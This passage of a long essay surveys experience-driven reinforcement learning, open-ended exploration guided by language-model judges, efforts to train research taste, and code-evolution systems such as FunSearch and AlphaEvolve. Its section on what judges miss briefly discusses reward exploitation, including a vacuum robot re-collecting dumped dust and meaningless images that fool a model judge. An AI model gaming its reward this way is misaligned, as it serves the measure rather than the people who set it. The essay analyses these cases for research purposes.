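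Silver and Sutton also object to training agents on human ratings. If an expert rates an agent's plans before anyone tries them, a plan that is better than the expert realises gets a low mark, and training steers the agent away from such plans. They call the result an "impenetrable ceiling". This goes too far, because people can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have found, just as anyone can quickly check a finished sudoku. The ceiling is therefore set by what raters can recognise, which may be well above what they can do. It is much lower in medicine, where nobody can tell from a description whether a new drug works.

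### The lesson of AlphaZero

Silver and Sutton's main evidence that a system can learn without human examples comes from games. In their account, AI went through an era of simulation, in which agents learned in simulators with clear rewards. AlphaZero kept improving with a larger network, more games and more thinking time, and they describe its scalability as "potentially unlimited". Researchers then largely dropped this approach for language models, which could handle a much wider range of tasks. Silver and Sutton think AI lost the ability to discover its own knowledge in this change, and they want to combine that ability with the range of language models.

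Sutton told Sequoia Capital that he felt "vindicated" when Silver's programs did better without human knowledge, though he added that the result could have gone either way. He sees language models as both an example of his argument for methods that scale with computing power and a warning against relying on human knowledge. They scaled enormously by training on text from the internet, which is finite.

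AlphaZero is weaker evidence about environments whose rules nobody has written down. Sutton himself points out that in Go the program is given the effect of each move, and that a proof checker provides the same kind of information in formal mathematics. AlphaProof relied on such a checker and also started from human proofs.

He also said that the field has no system that learns a model of its world and then plans with it. MuZero, which Silver helped to build, looks like a counterexample, since it learned Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a model it had learned. Sutton acknowledged that there might be one, and Javed narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions the agent has discovered for itself.

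### Four changes

Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from a long stream of experience. A chatbot usually answers a question and carries little or nothing over to the next conversation. The kind of language tutor they imagine would follow one pupil for months or years, and could choose a lesson that feels discouraging today because it helps later.

A reward that arrives a year later makes learning difficult, because the agent has to work out which of its many actions earned it. Reinforcement learning deals with this through a value function, a running estimate of the reward still to come. Suppose that on Monday the tutor expects its pupil to score 60 in the final exam, and after Monday's lesson it expects 66. Temporal difference learning, which Sutton described in 1988, moves the earlier estimate towards the later one:

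new estimate = old estimate + step size × (later estimate − old estimate)

With a step size of 0.5, Monday's estimate becomes 60 + 0.5 × (66 − 60), or 63, so the tutor learns something about the lesson long before the exam. Silver and Sutton complain that training on human ratings let developers skip value functions, because an expert judged the result immediately.

They also want agents to act in the world as well as exchange text with a user. An agent could operate a computer through the same screen and buttons a person uses, run code directly, or control a telescope or a laboratory robot. They see the beginnings of this in coding models that run their programs and learn from the results.

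The third change concerns rewards. A grounded reward measures what an action did in the environment. An expert's mark for a cake recipe is a prejudgement, but a report on how the cake tasted from somebody who ate it is grounded. A grounded reward can therefore come from a person, as long as the person judges after the consequences. Silver and Sutton's other examples include exam results, resting heart rate, carbon dioxide levels and the strength of a material in a simulator. Some of these depend on people more than others, since an exam measures only what its writers thought worth asking.

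Finally, they want agents to plan in ways that don't copy human reasoning. They think it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for thought, and expect a system that learns from experience to find more efficient ones. They also suggest that the agent learn a world model. A health assistant could use one to predict how recommending a gym or a podcast would affect a user's sleep and heart rate. It would recommend the better option, observe the result and correct the model. A language model could still help, for instance by proposing or evaluating actions.

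### One reward or many

Silver and Sutton also cite *Reward is Enough*, a 2021 paper they wrote with Satinder Singh and Doina Precup. It proposes the bolder hypothesis that intelligence and its associated abilities can emerge from maximising reward. Even a single simple reward might be enough if the environment is complex.

Suppose an agent runs a corner shop and its only reward is profit. To earn more, it has to do sums, recognise regular customers, bargain with suppliers, watch the weather before ordering ice cream, and notice when somebody is annoyed. It gets no separate reward for these skills, but they depend on the town around the shop as much as on the reward. In a simulated shop where customers buy at random, the agent would learn little more than a rule for setting prices from the same reward.

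The hypothesis is about what can emerge and doesn't specify how long it would take. Lehman and Stanley's hard maze is a reason for caution, because selecting for closeness to the exit rarely solved it. A defender could reply that a reward defines success without requiring the agent to move straight towards it, and that curiosity or a search for novelty could help the agent earn more reward later. On this reading, the hypothesis is compatible with much of the open-endedness tradition, which objects mainly to using the goal to guide every step.

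Silver and Sutton add in a footnote that the environment may include people and the reward may come from human feedback. This makes the hypothesis easier to believe but less useful to their case, since a chatbot trained on human ratings is also maximising a reward.

They accept that an agent pursuing one fixed signal wouldn't make a good general-purpose assistant, because users want different things. They propose a reward function that adapts to the user. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, select the measurements relevant to the user's goal, and combine them into one reward.

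Suppose a user asks an agent for help getting fitter, and the reward is the number of extra steps a day, in thousands, plus half the number of extra hours of sleep. Long walks late in the evening add 4,000 steps but reduce sleep by two hours, so they score 4 − 1 = 3. Short walks at lunchtime add 2,000 steps and one hour of sleep, so they score 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, and the agent recommends the evening walks. After a week the user complains of exhaustion, and the system halves the weight on steps and doubles the weight on sleep. The evening walks now score 2 − 2 = 0 and the lunchtime walks 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent recommends the lunchtime walks instead.

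Learning therefore happens at two levels. The agent maximises the measured signals, while the system adjusts how it combines them to make the user more satisfied. Silver and Sutton hope that a little human feedback can direct a lot of learning that happens without people. They only sketch the scheme and report no experiment with it, and critics consider it unsafe. It also depends on signals that can be measured. Steps and sleep are easy to track, but it could take years to find out whether a contract or a philosophical argument was any good.

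### An agent that sets its own problems

A user's goal doesn't tell an agent which skills to acquire on the way. Sutton's OaK architecture, short for Options and Knowledge, is a design for an agent that works this out for itself. According to MIT CSAIL, which hosted a talk on it, the agent keeps creating new abstractions in five steps. The robot vacuum cleaner can illustrate them:

1. The agent creates a feature, which is a pattern in what it senses. For the robot this could be the feel of carpet under its wheels.
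2. It poses the subproblem of achieving that feature, in this case getting onto the carpet.
3. It learns to solve the subproblem. The resulting behaviour is an option, a way of acting that lasts for many small movements.
4. It learns a model of the option, such as how long the trip to the carpet takes and how much battery it uses.
5. It plans with these models, so it can compare whole routes through the flat without calculating every turn of its wheels.

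The commentator Uzwyshyn compares this to an infant in a playroom finding out which things respond when it handles them. Sutton wants the agent to form its own abstractions because, as he told Sequoia Capital, the right ones depend on the world the agent is in.

OaK comes close to open-endedness. POET invents obstacle courses, while OaK invents goals within a single world, and in both cases solving one problem can supply the means to solve another. *Can the OaK Architecture Unlock General AI?*, an online summary by Data Party THU, calls OaK "open-ended". A familiar difficulty is that nearly any pattern could become a feature, including the exact number of dust grains in a corner, so an agent could set itself endless subproblems of no use to anyone. Unlike novelty search, OaK has one defence against this, because the agent also has a main reward, and a skill that never helps it plan for more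 of that reward is not worth keeping.

OaK is still a plan. The blogger galtay, who reported on a version of the talk at a 2025 conference, thought that Sutton was explaining ideas he hadn't fully worked out yet. One unsolved problem is that every part of OaK has to keep learning, and neural networks that do this tend to overwrite what they already know. Sutton calls this problem "totally curable" with the right algorithm, which he hopes to build over the next couple of years.

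### Sutton against frozen models

In August 2025 Sutton wrote that AI had "to a large extent" lost its way, according to Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025). The abstract of *The Oak Architecture*, his talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, uses the milder "to an extent". His opinion of language models had not softened by May 2026, when MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), covered one of his lectures and reported that he considers them a "dead end" as a route to superintelligence.

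Sutton made a more specific complaint about language models to Sequoia Capital: "Their weights never change." A chatbot may talk to millions of people, but its network stays as it was when its developers finished training it. Sutton still calls such models an "amazing scientific breakthrough" in the use of language. He puts language at 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence, though he gives no basis for the figure.

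He wants the weights to change because of what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis. The world contains many other agents, each as complex as the learner, so no agent can hold a complete model of it. An agent's knowledge is a rough approximation, which it needs to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in.

Huang suggested that a model could keep general skills in its weights and store what it learns about each user in its context. Javed replied with the example of people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years some learn to walk again by watching their feet. He thinks changes this deep require new weights. He also mentioned an exception to Sutton's claim, a tool from the coding company Cursor that updates its weights using data from many users at once. He considers this inefficient because one user can't teach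 the model something specific.

### Two versions of the case

In their essay, Silver and Sutton allow for starting with human data. They remark that experience and human data "are not exact opposites", since a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of that experience. Javed accepts any amount of pretraining, provided that the model can keep learning afterwards. Sutton says that prior knowledge and learning should work together, and expects that developers will one day copy an experienced robot instead of training each new one from scratch.

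Ineffable Intelligence has adopted a much stricter version. According to The Decoder, Silver says the company aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, promises "No pre-training. No imitation", only an agent that learns from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". *The Superlearner*, by Index Ventures, another investor, describes a system that would keep discovering knowledge and skills until it had rediscovered and surpassed humanity's greatest inventions, including language, science and mathematics.

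The company has announced funding, computing and staff, but doesn't appear to have published any research results. Besides its April 2026 funding round, it received backing from Sovereign AI (2026), a British state fund that also gives start-ups access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). Kahn reports that it named six more co-founders in September.

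The phrase "a world built to teach it" suggests a simulation, and Fast AI Jobs' *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes* (2026) lists a job at Ineffable with that title. This puts the company at odds with Sutton, who told Sequoia Capital that any simulation of the world is "microscopic" compared with the world itself. Javed accepts learning in simulators only if the agents build them themselves. Silver's agent would need no human examples, but people would still have to decide what its world contains, as they did for POET and XLand.

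### How slow is a start from nothing?

The main objection to the strict version is that exploration without human knowledge is far too slow in a complex world. Suppose a task requires 20 correct choices in a row, with four options each time and a reward only at the end. There are 4²⁰ possible sequences, about 1.1 trillion, so an agent that tries a thousand random sequences a second would need about 35 years on average. If a recording of a person shows it the first 15 choices, only 1,024 sequences remain, and it would need about a second.

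Real systems have run into the same problem, including agents without an exploration bonus on Montezuma's Revenge. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, began by imitating recordings of human games, although Silver and Sutton list StarCraft II among the successes of self-play. Three of Silver's new co-founders, Wojciech Czarnecki, Junhyuk Oh and Chris Apps, co-wrote the AlphaStar paper, so the company's founders know this problem well.

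EQT Ventures, another supporter of Ineffable, answers the objection by pointing to evolution, which had no earlier intelligence to imitate and still produced minds that discover mathematics. This shows that starting from nothing can work. But EQT also writes, in the same passage, that evolution took billions of years, and the objection is about how long the process takes.

A better reply is that an agent doesn't have to explore at random. If it notices when a choice opens up something new, and can return to that point, the 20 choices in the example take at most 80 attempts, four for each. Go-Explore works in a similar way, which is how it got so far in Montezuma's Revenge even without knowledge of the game. OaK's subproblems would also break a long task into short ones. But in a rich world, something new happens after almost every action, and most of it doesn't help the agent make progress,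 so the agent still needs a way to tell which changes matter.

Huang illustrated the objection with school, where pupils learn from answers that other people supply. Sutton replied that school accounts for a tiny fraction of what people learn. Nobody shows children which muscles to move when they speak, so they learn by trying, and squirrels manage impressive feats without lessons. This is convincing for movement, but Huang pointed out that squirrels can't prove theorems. Alfred Lin, the other interviewer, later added that the human brain has hardly changed in 10,000 years, but pupils today can absorb the knowledge gathered over that time much faster at school than by experience.

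Javed answered by counting human culture as experience. He wants agents to learn from it as they encounter it, and then to form new abstractions that nobody has taught them. Such an agent could read every book ever written and still be consistent with the mild version of the case.

If Ineffable holds to what its investors promise, it can't give this answer, and its agents couldn't, for example, learn English. Agents in a simulated world might well develop signals to coordinate with each other. But English words are conventions that particular people settled on, so however long the agents explored, they couldn't work out what "Tuesday" means until somebody talked to them.

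## Who decides what is worth exploring

An exploring agent has more things to try than time to try them, however much it already knows. Open-endedness researchers increasingly let a foundation model choose what to try, while Silver and Sutton would rather the agent rely on rewards measured in its environment.

The disagreement may also be more fundamental. Lehman and Stanley designed novelty search to work without a goal, while Silver and Sutton think that maximising a reward may be enough to produce intelligence. Formally, though, novelty search also maximises a reward, which it gives for novelty.

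### Novelty as a reward

In novelty search, a behaviour earns less reward once the archive holds something similar. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the same action in the same situation earns the same reward on average, and this still holds if the archive, A, counts as part of the situation. The reward for a behaviour x is then r(x, A), the novelty of x measured against A, and A grows to include x if x is novel enough. The formula for r never changes, but an agent that observes only its position, and not the archive, cannot tell why the reward for reaching a place has dropped.

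So a system can pursue a reward without aiming for a fixed end state, and novelty search is not a counterexample to the hypothesis that reward is enough. But almost any consistent behaviour maximises some reward, so describing novelty search as reward maximisation doesn't settle which reward to choose.

Novelty search also differs from an agent that maximises its total novelty reward in how far ahead it looks. Suppose each has two attempts left. Reaching an unvisited corner earns 3 and leads nowhere, while picking up a key earns 2 and opens a room worth 10. Novelty search chooses whatever is newest now, so it goes to the corner and then picks up the key, for a total of 5. The reward-maximising agent takes the key first and then enters the room, for a total of 12. But that agent has to work out which dull-looking steps lead to novelty later, which is the problem novelty search was meant to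 avoid.

QD-Rec, a recommendation system by Ishida and colleagues, scores quality and novelty separately. It picks items from a fixed pool, such as companies that a buyer might acquire. To choose the next item to evaluate, it adds each item's estimated quality to a bonus equal to its distance from the most similar item in the archive. Suppose one company has an estimated quality of 0.7 but a bonus of only 0.1, because it is very similar to a company in the archive. Another has an estimated quality of 0.4 and a bonus of 0.7. The system evaluates the second company because its total is 1.1, compared with 0.8 for the first. Once that company is in the archive, its bonus falls to zero.

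The estimate of quality, however, learns only from the quality scores, so the bonus affects what the system tries but not what it counts as good. Both camps could accept this arrangement but would still argue about where the quality scores come from. In three of the four areas where Ishida and colleagues tested QD-Rec, a language model supplied the scores. In the fourth, children's books, they used real readers' ratings.

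### Asking a language model what is boring

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, used a language model to decide what is interesting. Lehman and the other two co-authors, Stanley and Clune, had earlier argued against fixed goals, and now proposed relying on a model trained on human data. They thought that the many attempts to define interestingness with a formula had all failed in the same way, because a system that optimises the formula finds things that score well but that nobody wants.

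Checking that a task is learnable doesn't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that rearranges silverware forever, because each arrangement is slightly new and learnable. People see at once that this is pointless, though they would struggle to explain why. They also often write about what bores them, so Zhang and colleagues expected a language model to have picked up this sense from its training data.

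Their method, OMNI, chooses what an agent should practise next:

1. It tests the agent on the available tasks at regular intervals and keeps two running averages of its success on each, one that reacts quickly and one that reacts slowly. The gap between them measures learning progress. A fall in success counts as well as a rise, so the agent returns to tasks it is forgetting.
2. It gives tasks with more learning progress a higher chance of selection.
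3. It tells a language model which tasks the agent already does well and asks which of the others people would find interesting to learn next.
4. It multiplies the chance of every task that the model calls boring by 0.001.

Suppose an agent's learning progress gives it a 0.3 chance of practising "make a stone pickaxe", 0.3 for "collect seven wood" and 0.4 for "collect eight wood". If the model classifies both wood tasks as boring, their chances fall to 0.0003 and 0.0004. After the chances are rescaled to add up to 1, the agent practises making the pickaxe 99.8 percent of the time.

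The main test used Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The researchers took 15 tasks they considered interesting and added 90 boring ones, which repeated the interesting tasks with different numbers, and 1,023 impossible ones. They also used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, and AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen. The table shows the median number of tasks the agent learned across ten runs.

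| Test | Tasks chosen at random | Learning progress alone | Learning progress and the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks (105) | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks only (15) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

Learning progress alone comes closest here to the experience-first answer, because it depends entirely on the agent's measured success. In Crafter it produced most of the improvement, taking the agent from 4 tasks to 55. The language model added 27 more. Its choices didn't narrow the agent's skills, since the researchers had labelled at least 67 of the 82 tasks boring. The agent probably learned many of these in passing, because making tools requires collecting wood several times.

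The language model had an easy job in Crafter, however, because "collect seven wood" is obviously a repeat of "collect wood". Zhang and colleagues also tried combined tasks and tasks that were the same under another name, such as "gather wood", and the method still did best. When they replaced the language model with an oracle that stood in for perfect judgement, the results barely improved. This shows that the model's judgements about which tasks were dull matched the researchers', but not that it could recognise a stepping stone that looks dull, such as grinding one more lens before the telescope was invented.

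The kitchen test was different because it had infinitely many possible tasks and GPT-4 had to invent them. It proposed tasks such as slicing a potato with a knife, and wrote code to check whether the agent had done them. The two rival methods used random combinations of up to ten conditions. One combination was to break an egg, put a potato in the sink and slice the bread. Most of these tasks were too hard to learn from. The result is good evidence that sensible proposals beat random ones, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from picking interesting tasks and how much from picking feasible ones.

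### Writing the tasks as code

In all three tests the researchers had supplied the world. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, let the language model write that too, within an existing physics simulator. Their system repeats a loop:

1. It keeps an archive of earlier tasks, both solved and failed, which starts with a few descriptions that the researchers wrote.
2. It picks a stored task at random, retrieves the tasks most like it, and asks a language model for a new one that is interesting and within the robot's reach.
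3. A language model turns the description into code for the simulated world, the reward and a check for success. If the code doesn't run, the model sees the error message and tries again, up to five times.
4. A language model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive, and the system discards it if the model finds it uninteresting.
5. A simulated robot trains on the task by reinforcement learning, starting from the network that solved the most similar earlier task.
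6. If the robot passes the success check, the task enters the archive. If not, the language model changes the environment, for example by making it simpler. After a limited number of attempts the task enters the archive as a failure.

In one run, after the robot had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, the model proposed a bridge with both. The robot learned to cross it by building on what it had learned on the bridge with moving segments. In the same run, the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, and the later tasks with platforms did not involve pushing.

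The language model judges a task before the robot has tried anything, which is the kind of prejudgement Silver and Sutton object to. But it judges only whether the task is worth including. The robot's reward is grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense because it depends on what happens in the simulator, although a model wrote the formula. The two camps disagree about who should choose the tasks and how far to trust scoring rules that no person has checked. Faldor and colleagues asked 50 people to assess the robots' attempts, and their verdicts matched the success check 72.7 percent of the time.

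To find out what the judge contributed, the researchers ran the system without it, removing the request for interesting tasks from the prompts and skipping step 4. They also ran a version without the archive, then compared all three in two ways.

The first was variety, which they measured by converting each task's description and code into a point on a two-dimensional grid and counting how many squares the tasks filled. The full system filled significantly more squares than either reduced version. The comparison used only three runs per version, and in these runs the program skipped the training and counted every task as solved, so it measures the variety of the ideas, not of the robot's skills.

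The second comparison measured progress over five runs with real training. Faldor and colleagues counted newly solved tasks, as Wang and colleagues had done for POET, but only those that a language model judged interesting. The full system did significantly better, and its count kept rising for as long as they could run it. But this comparison is partly circular, because a system that asks a language model for interesting tasks has an advantage when a language model also judges whether the results are interesting.

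Neither comparison tests whether the judge's choices make an agent better at tasks that others set. The system trained a separate specialist network for each task, and Faldor and colleagues say they provide no evidence of how well these specialists generalise. They also can't rule out that the model reproduced environments from its training data, though they found no copies online. They suggest that a growing archive of discoveries might extend the model's judgement beyond human data, but leave this for future research.

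### Picbreeder without the people

Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, allows a more direct test of machine taste because there is a human record to compare with. Earle and colleagues rebuilt it and replaced the visitors with vision-language models, which process images as well as text.

Ten copies of the model worked in parallel on one shared archive. Each began a session by looking at 100 published pictures, including the best rated, the newest and some chosen at random. It either continued from one of them or started afresh, bred pictures as the visitors had done, and after 20 generations published one with a title. Fresh copies of the model rated the published pictures from 1 to 5. Each experiment ran for 2,000 sessions, and the researchers repeated it six times, mostly with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

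They scored the archives in several ways. One score measures how closely the best picture in the archive matches each of 1,824 names of common objects, such as "car". Another measures visual spread. A program selects 100 pictures that represent the archive, then calculates how large the circles around them must be to cover the rest. If the archive is mostly fox-shaped blobs, small circles are enough. A third score does the same with a model's one-sentence caption for each picture. Higher is better for all three.

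| Who chose the pictures | Recognisable objects | Visual spread | Spread of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choice) | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Gemini, default settings | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Gemini, with a quarter of its selections replaced by random ones | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| Gemini, with 1,000 different personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Human visitors | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

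With its default settings, the model produced no more visual variety than random choice. It did much better at producing recognisable objects, closing most of the gap between random choice and people. But its instructions told it to evolve pictures that resemble familiar objects, which nobody had asked Picbreeder's visitors to do. To that extent the model was following a goal, and its score for recognisable objects measures how well it met that goal.

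The low variety came from repetition. Default archives contained dozens of trivial variations on the same few forms, such as foxes and fishbones, and the model reused the same published pictures as starting points far more often than people did. People also made bigger leaps between pictures. The visitors' car had a face and a frog among its ancestors, whereas a similar car from the model descended from a hood ornament, a dashboard, a car seat and an abstract bird.

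Giving the model more memory did not steadily increase the visual spread of its pictures. Spread was 0.527 when the model could see only the current pictures, 0.614 when it could also see the previous step, 0.583 with two steps and 0.512 with ten. It rose again to 0.595 when the model could see its whole session, but in that case the model was also told to explain how its picture differed from the existing ones, which may have caused the increase. With ten steps of memory, separate runs produced many near-photographic pictures of soda cans seen from above.

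Each run started from different random pictures, so their convergence on soda cans reflects the model's own tendencies. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than its predecessor and often filled its archives with mushroom shapes, while smaller models drifted into visual noise. Randomly assigning the agents to different Gemini models was worse at producing recognisable objects than using Gemini 2.5 Pro throughout.

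This evidence is about pictures and mostly one family of models, so it doesn't show that models converge as much when they write or propose experiments. It fits Hughes and colleagues' view that a trained model draws on one fixed distribution. Copies of a single model don't differ in taste as Picbreeder's visitors did. The site probably had thousands of visitors, and one of them bred mainly clean basic shapes.

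The 1,000 personalities were an attempt to make up for it. A language model wrote short descriptions, such as a preference for images that evoke the smell of campfire smoke, and each session began with one of them. With only ten personalities, each seems to have kept to its own part of the archive. One, looking for the red of terracotta clay, published near-identical red squares. With 1,000, an agent rarely found its own earlier work among the pictures it was shown and often had to start from somebody else's. Earle and colleagues suggest that this friction is useful, and variety rose well above the level reached by random choice.

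But 10 to 20 percent of the pictures in these archives were busy psychedelic patterns that nobody could interpret. Earle and colleagues compare them to adversarial attacks, images that make a network detect something that isn't there. The patterns scored very highly for the spread of their captions, the only score in the table on which the agents beat people. The search over many candidates had found pictures that a model scored highly even though they meant nothing to people.

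### Training research judgement

If models start with mediocre taste, training might improve it. Several groups have tried this for scientific research, and the first difficulty is finding a signal to train on.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses other scientists' reactions, mainly citations, to measure which ideas are worth exploring. It trains one model by reinforcement learning to judge research ideas, and another to propose ideas that such a judge would rate highly. The judge outperformed strong language models, including on papers from later years and on fields it had not seen in training. This suggests that scientists' preferences have a stable pattern that a model can learn. But citations record what scientists chose to build on, so the judge learns the community's taste, including any blind spots.

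People may not share a single taste that a machine could learn. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) treats this as an empirical question. Its statistical model uses one set of weights for all evaluators, plus a correction for each evaluator that stays small unless the data require a larger one. Large corrections would mean that different mathematical communities find different things interesting. *DiSARM* (2026) examined a simpler judgement, how surprising a pattern in a dataset is, and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings correlate positively with people's.

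*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) defines taste as the ability to choose the direction whose advantage appears only in later work. For example, tidy code and hasty code can pass the same tests on the day they are written, but the tidy code makes later changes easier. The researchers collect forks where an AI agent could have taken either of two directions, run both branches to the end, and score the results. A model then sees only what was known at the fork and picks a branch. If it picks the better one at 70 forks out of 100, its taste score is 0.7, while choosing at random would give about 0.5. Both camps could use this measure, because it doesn't depend on whether the model learned its judgement from books or from experience.

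The most prominent attempt comes from Inherent, a London company founded by former DeepMind researchers. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Edward Hughes, was the first author of the 2024 position paper, so one of the main advocates of open-endedness is now training judgement by reinforcement learning. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri et al., 2026), with Hughes as a joint last author, describes an agent called Faraday, a fairly small model (27 billion parameters) that plans experiments and leaves the programming to a larger coding agent.

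Faraday practises by reproducing figures from published papers without seeing the original plots, on limited time and computing. The initial set had 310 tasks from 100 papers. Since papers leave out so much, the agent has to form hypotheses about what the researchers did and test them. According to Inherent's *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), successful replication also needs good experimental design and sensible use of resources, which the company collectively calls "research taste".

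The reward comes from a language model. Two copies of the same model may mark the same work differently, and this noise makes training unstable. Inherent therefore generates a separate marking scheme for each task and combines several marks. It reports that the resulting judge agrees with human experts more closely than a plain language model does. After training, Faraday outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on unfamiliar replication tasks, with no reward to guide it during the test.

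The training mixes the two approaches. Faraday learns from the results of its own experiments, as Silver and Sutton recommend, and the judge marks its work after the experiments have run. But the judge is a model of expert opinion, and in a replication test the paper being replicated supplies the question. Assodigitale's *Inherent* (2026), which relays a report by TechCrunch, stresses that the results are the company's own claims about one task. Inherent hopes to move on to vaguer tasks and eventually to imaginary papers, which would require Faraday to produce a new result without knowing it, but the company doesn't report having done so. The Next Web's *Ex-DeepMind researchers raised $50M to build AI* describes Inherent's bet as agents that search through hypotheses quickly while people provide the judgement and taste.

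### What both kinds of judge miss

Zhang and colleagues predicted in 2023 that a model of interestingness would go wrong once a system optimised against it, and proposed retraining it regularly on new human feedback. The psychedelic pictures look like an early case. Using different models for different jobs can help a little. Ishida and colleagues, for instance, used one company's models to write proposals and another company's to judge them, because models tend to favour their own output. Measured rewards can be exploited in the same way, as when a robot vacuum cleaner empties its bag to collect the dust again. That is easier to catch, since somebody can look at the floor, but there is no comparable way to check whether a research direction was interesting.

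A discovery whose value appears late is a harder case for both camps. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on peas in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900. A judge trained on what biologists were writing and citing in 1870 would probably have given them a low score. The environment gave Mendel a clear result, a ratio of about three to one between two kinds of plant, but nothing he could measure in his garden showed that the ratio would become a foundation of genetics. An agent rewarded for better crops would have waited decades for the discovery to earn a reward.

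Silver and Sutton would use a value function to decide what is worth exploring, which lets an agent learn from its own predictions long before the final reward arrives. This works when the agent has been through many similar chains of events, as a language tutor has with many lessons and exams. When a discovery happens only once, the agent has no earlier chain to learn from. An agent that had run thousands of experiments might still learn which kinds tend to lead to rewards later, and that would be taste in the sense of *The Tasteful Agent*, learned from outcomes instead of from books.

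The two positions are therefore closer than their slogans suggest, because both need an early prediction of what will matter. A foundation model has the advantage of starting with one, while an agent that learns only from outcomes has to fail many times first. It is unclear whether the inherited prediction becomes a handicap once the search goes beyond what people have written about.

Researchers could test this by giving the same agent the same amount of computing and choosing its tasks in three ways: by measured learning progress and value estimates, by a language model's judgement, or by both. The world would need invented rules, like those of XLand, so that the language model couldn't rely on what it had read. The final test would have to use tasks that neither method had chosen, with results that a program can measure, because OMNI-EPIC's progress score shows the problem with having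 a model judge the kind of work models produce.

The length of the run matters most, because OMNI's results suggest that the language model would lead early on. If it kept its lead as the agent moved further from anything in human writing, the result would support the open-endedness camp. If the agent guided by outcomes overtook it, Silver and Sutton would be right about the ceiling. The researchers would also have to pursue some of the tasks that the language model rejected. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether it had rejected good ones, just as a bank that tracks only the loans it grants never finds out about the good borrowers it refused. Pursuing some rejected tasks may do little harm. In the Picbreeder study, replacing a quarter of the model's selections with random ones increased the variety of the pictures and left them just as recognisable.

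## What produces the discoveries: the model, the search or the person who sets the problem

Deciding what to explore is easier when solutions can be scored. In code evolution, a person states a problem and writes an evaluator, a program that automatically scores candidate solutions. A language model then repeatedly rewrites programs to raise the score. The results can be credited partly to the model, which learned from human writing, and partly to the search, which keeps or discards the model's proposals based on their measured scores.

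### How code evolution works

A common test problem is to fit 26 circles of any size into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. Five rows of five equal circles, each with a radius of 0.1, give a total of 2.5. A 26th circle with a radius of about 0.041 fits in a gap between four of them, which brings the total to 2.541. The best known packings reach about 2.636. Finding such a packing is hard, but a program can quickly check it for overlaps and add up the radii.

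Li, Zang and Münchmeyer (2026), in *MadEvolve*, describe a loop modelled on DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Applied to circle packing, it would go as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from its archive of earlier programs, usually one with a high score.
2. It picks a few more programs as inspiration, such as the best so far and some with a different structure.
3. It puts their code and scores into a prompt that asks a language model to improve the parent.
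4. The model proposes a change, which can be a small edit or a complete rewrite.
5. The evaluator runs the new program and scores the packing it produces.
6. The system updates the archive with the new program and its score.

Many systems arrange the archive as a quality-diversity grid. They may also divide it into islands, separate populations that occasionally exchange programs. Li and colleagues started the loop from human-written algorithms for three cosmology problems and improved on all three. They chose problems with a measurable result because they think language models struggle to judge whether their own findings are important or correct.

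### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) made its best-known discovery on the cap set problem, which resembles the card game Set. Each card has four features with three possible values each. Three cards form a set if, for every feature, their values are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of cards that contains no set. With four features, the largest cap set has 20 cards. With eight features, there are 6,561 cards, and nobody knows the size of the largest cap set.

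The researchers wrote a program that goes through the cards in order of priority and keeps each one that doesn't complete a set with two cards already kept. The language model rewrote only the function that assigns the priorities. For example, if each feature has the value 0, 1 or 2, the function could put cards without a 2 first. With two features, the program then keeps 00, 01, 10 and 11. Each of the other five cards would complete a set with two of these, so the program stops at four, which is the maximum. With eight features, the same function gives 2⁸, or 256 cards. The best function FunSearch found gives 512, while the previous record was 496.

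The model was a version of Google's PaLM 2 adapted for code, and only 4 of 140 runs found the record, according to *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026). The frozen model still made a discovery because the evaluator could pick out the few runs that succeeded. But people had chosen the problem and written the program around the function.

AlphaEvolve (2025) can rewrite whole programs and optimize for several scores at once. One of its results concerns the kissing number, the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. On a table, six coins fit around a seventh, and in three dimensions the number is 12. In eleven dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 balls, one more than the previous best, according to figures collected in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026). A program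 can confirm the arrangement by checking the distances between about 175,000 pairs of balls, but this doesn't show that 594 is impossible.

*AgentDiscover* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved the best known results on about a fifth of more than fifty open problems. It also notes that the language model only proposes candidates, inside a fixed loop that people designed.

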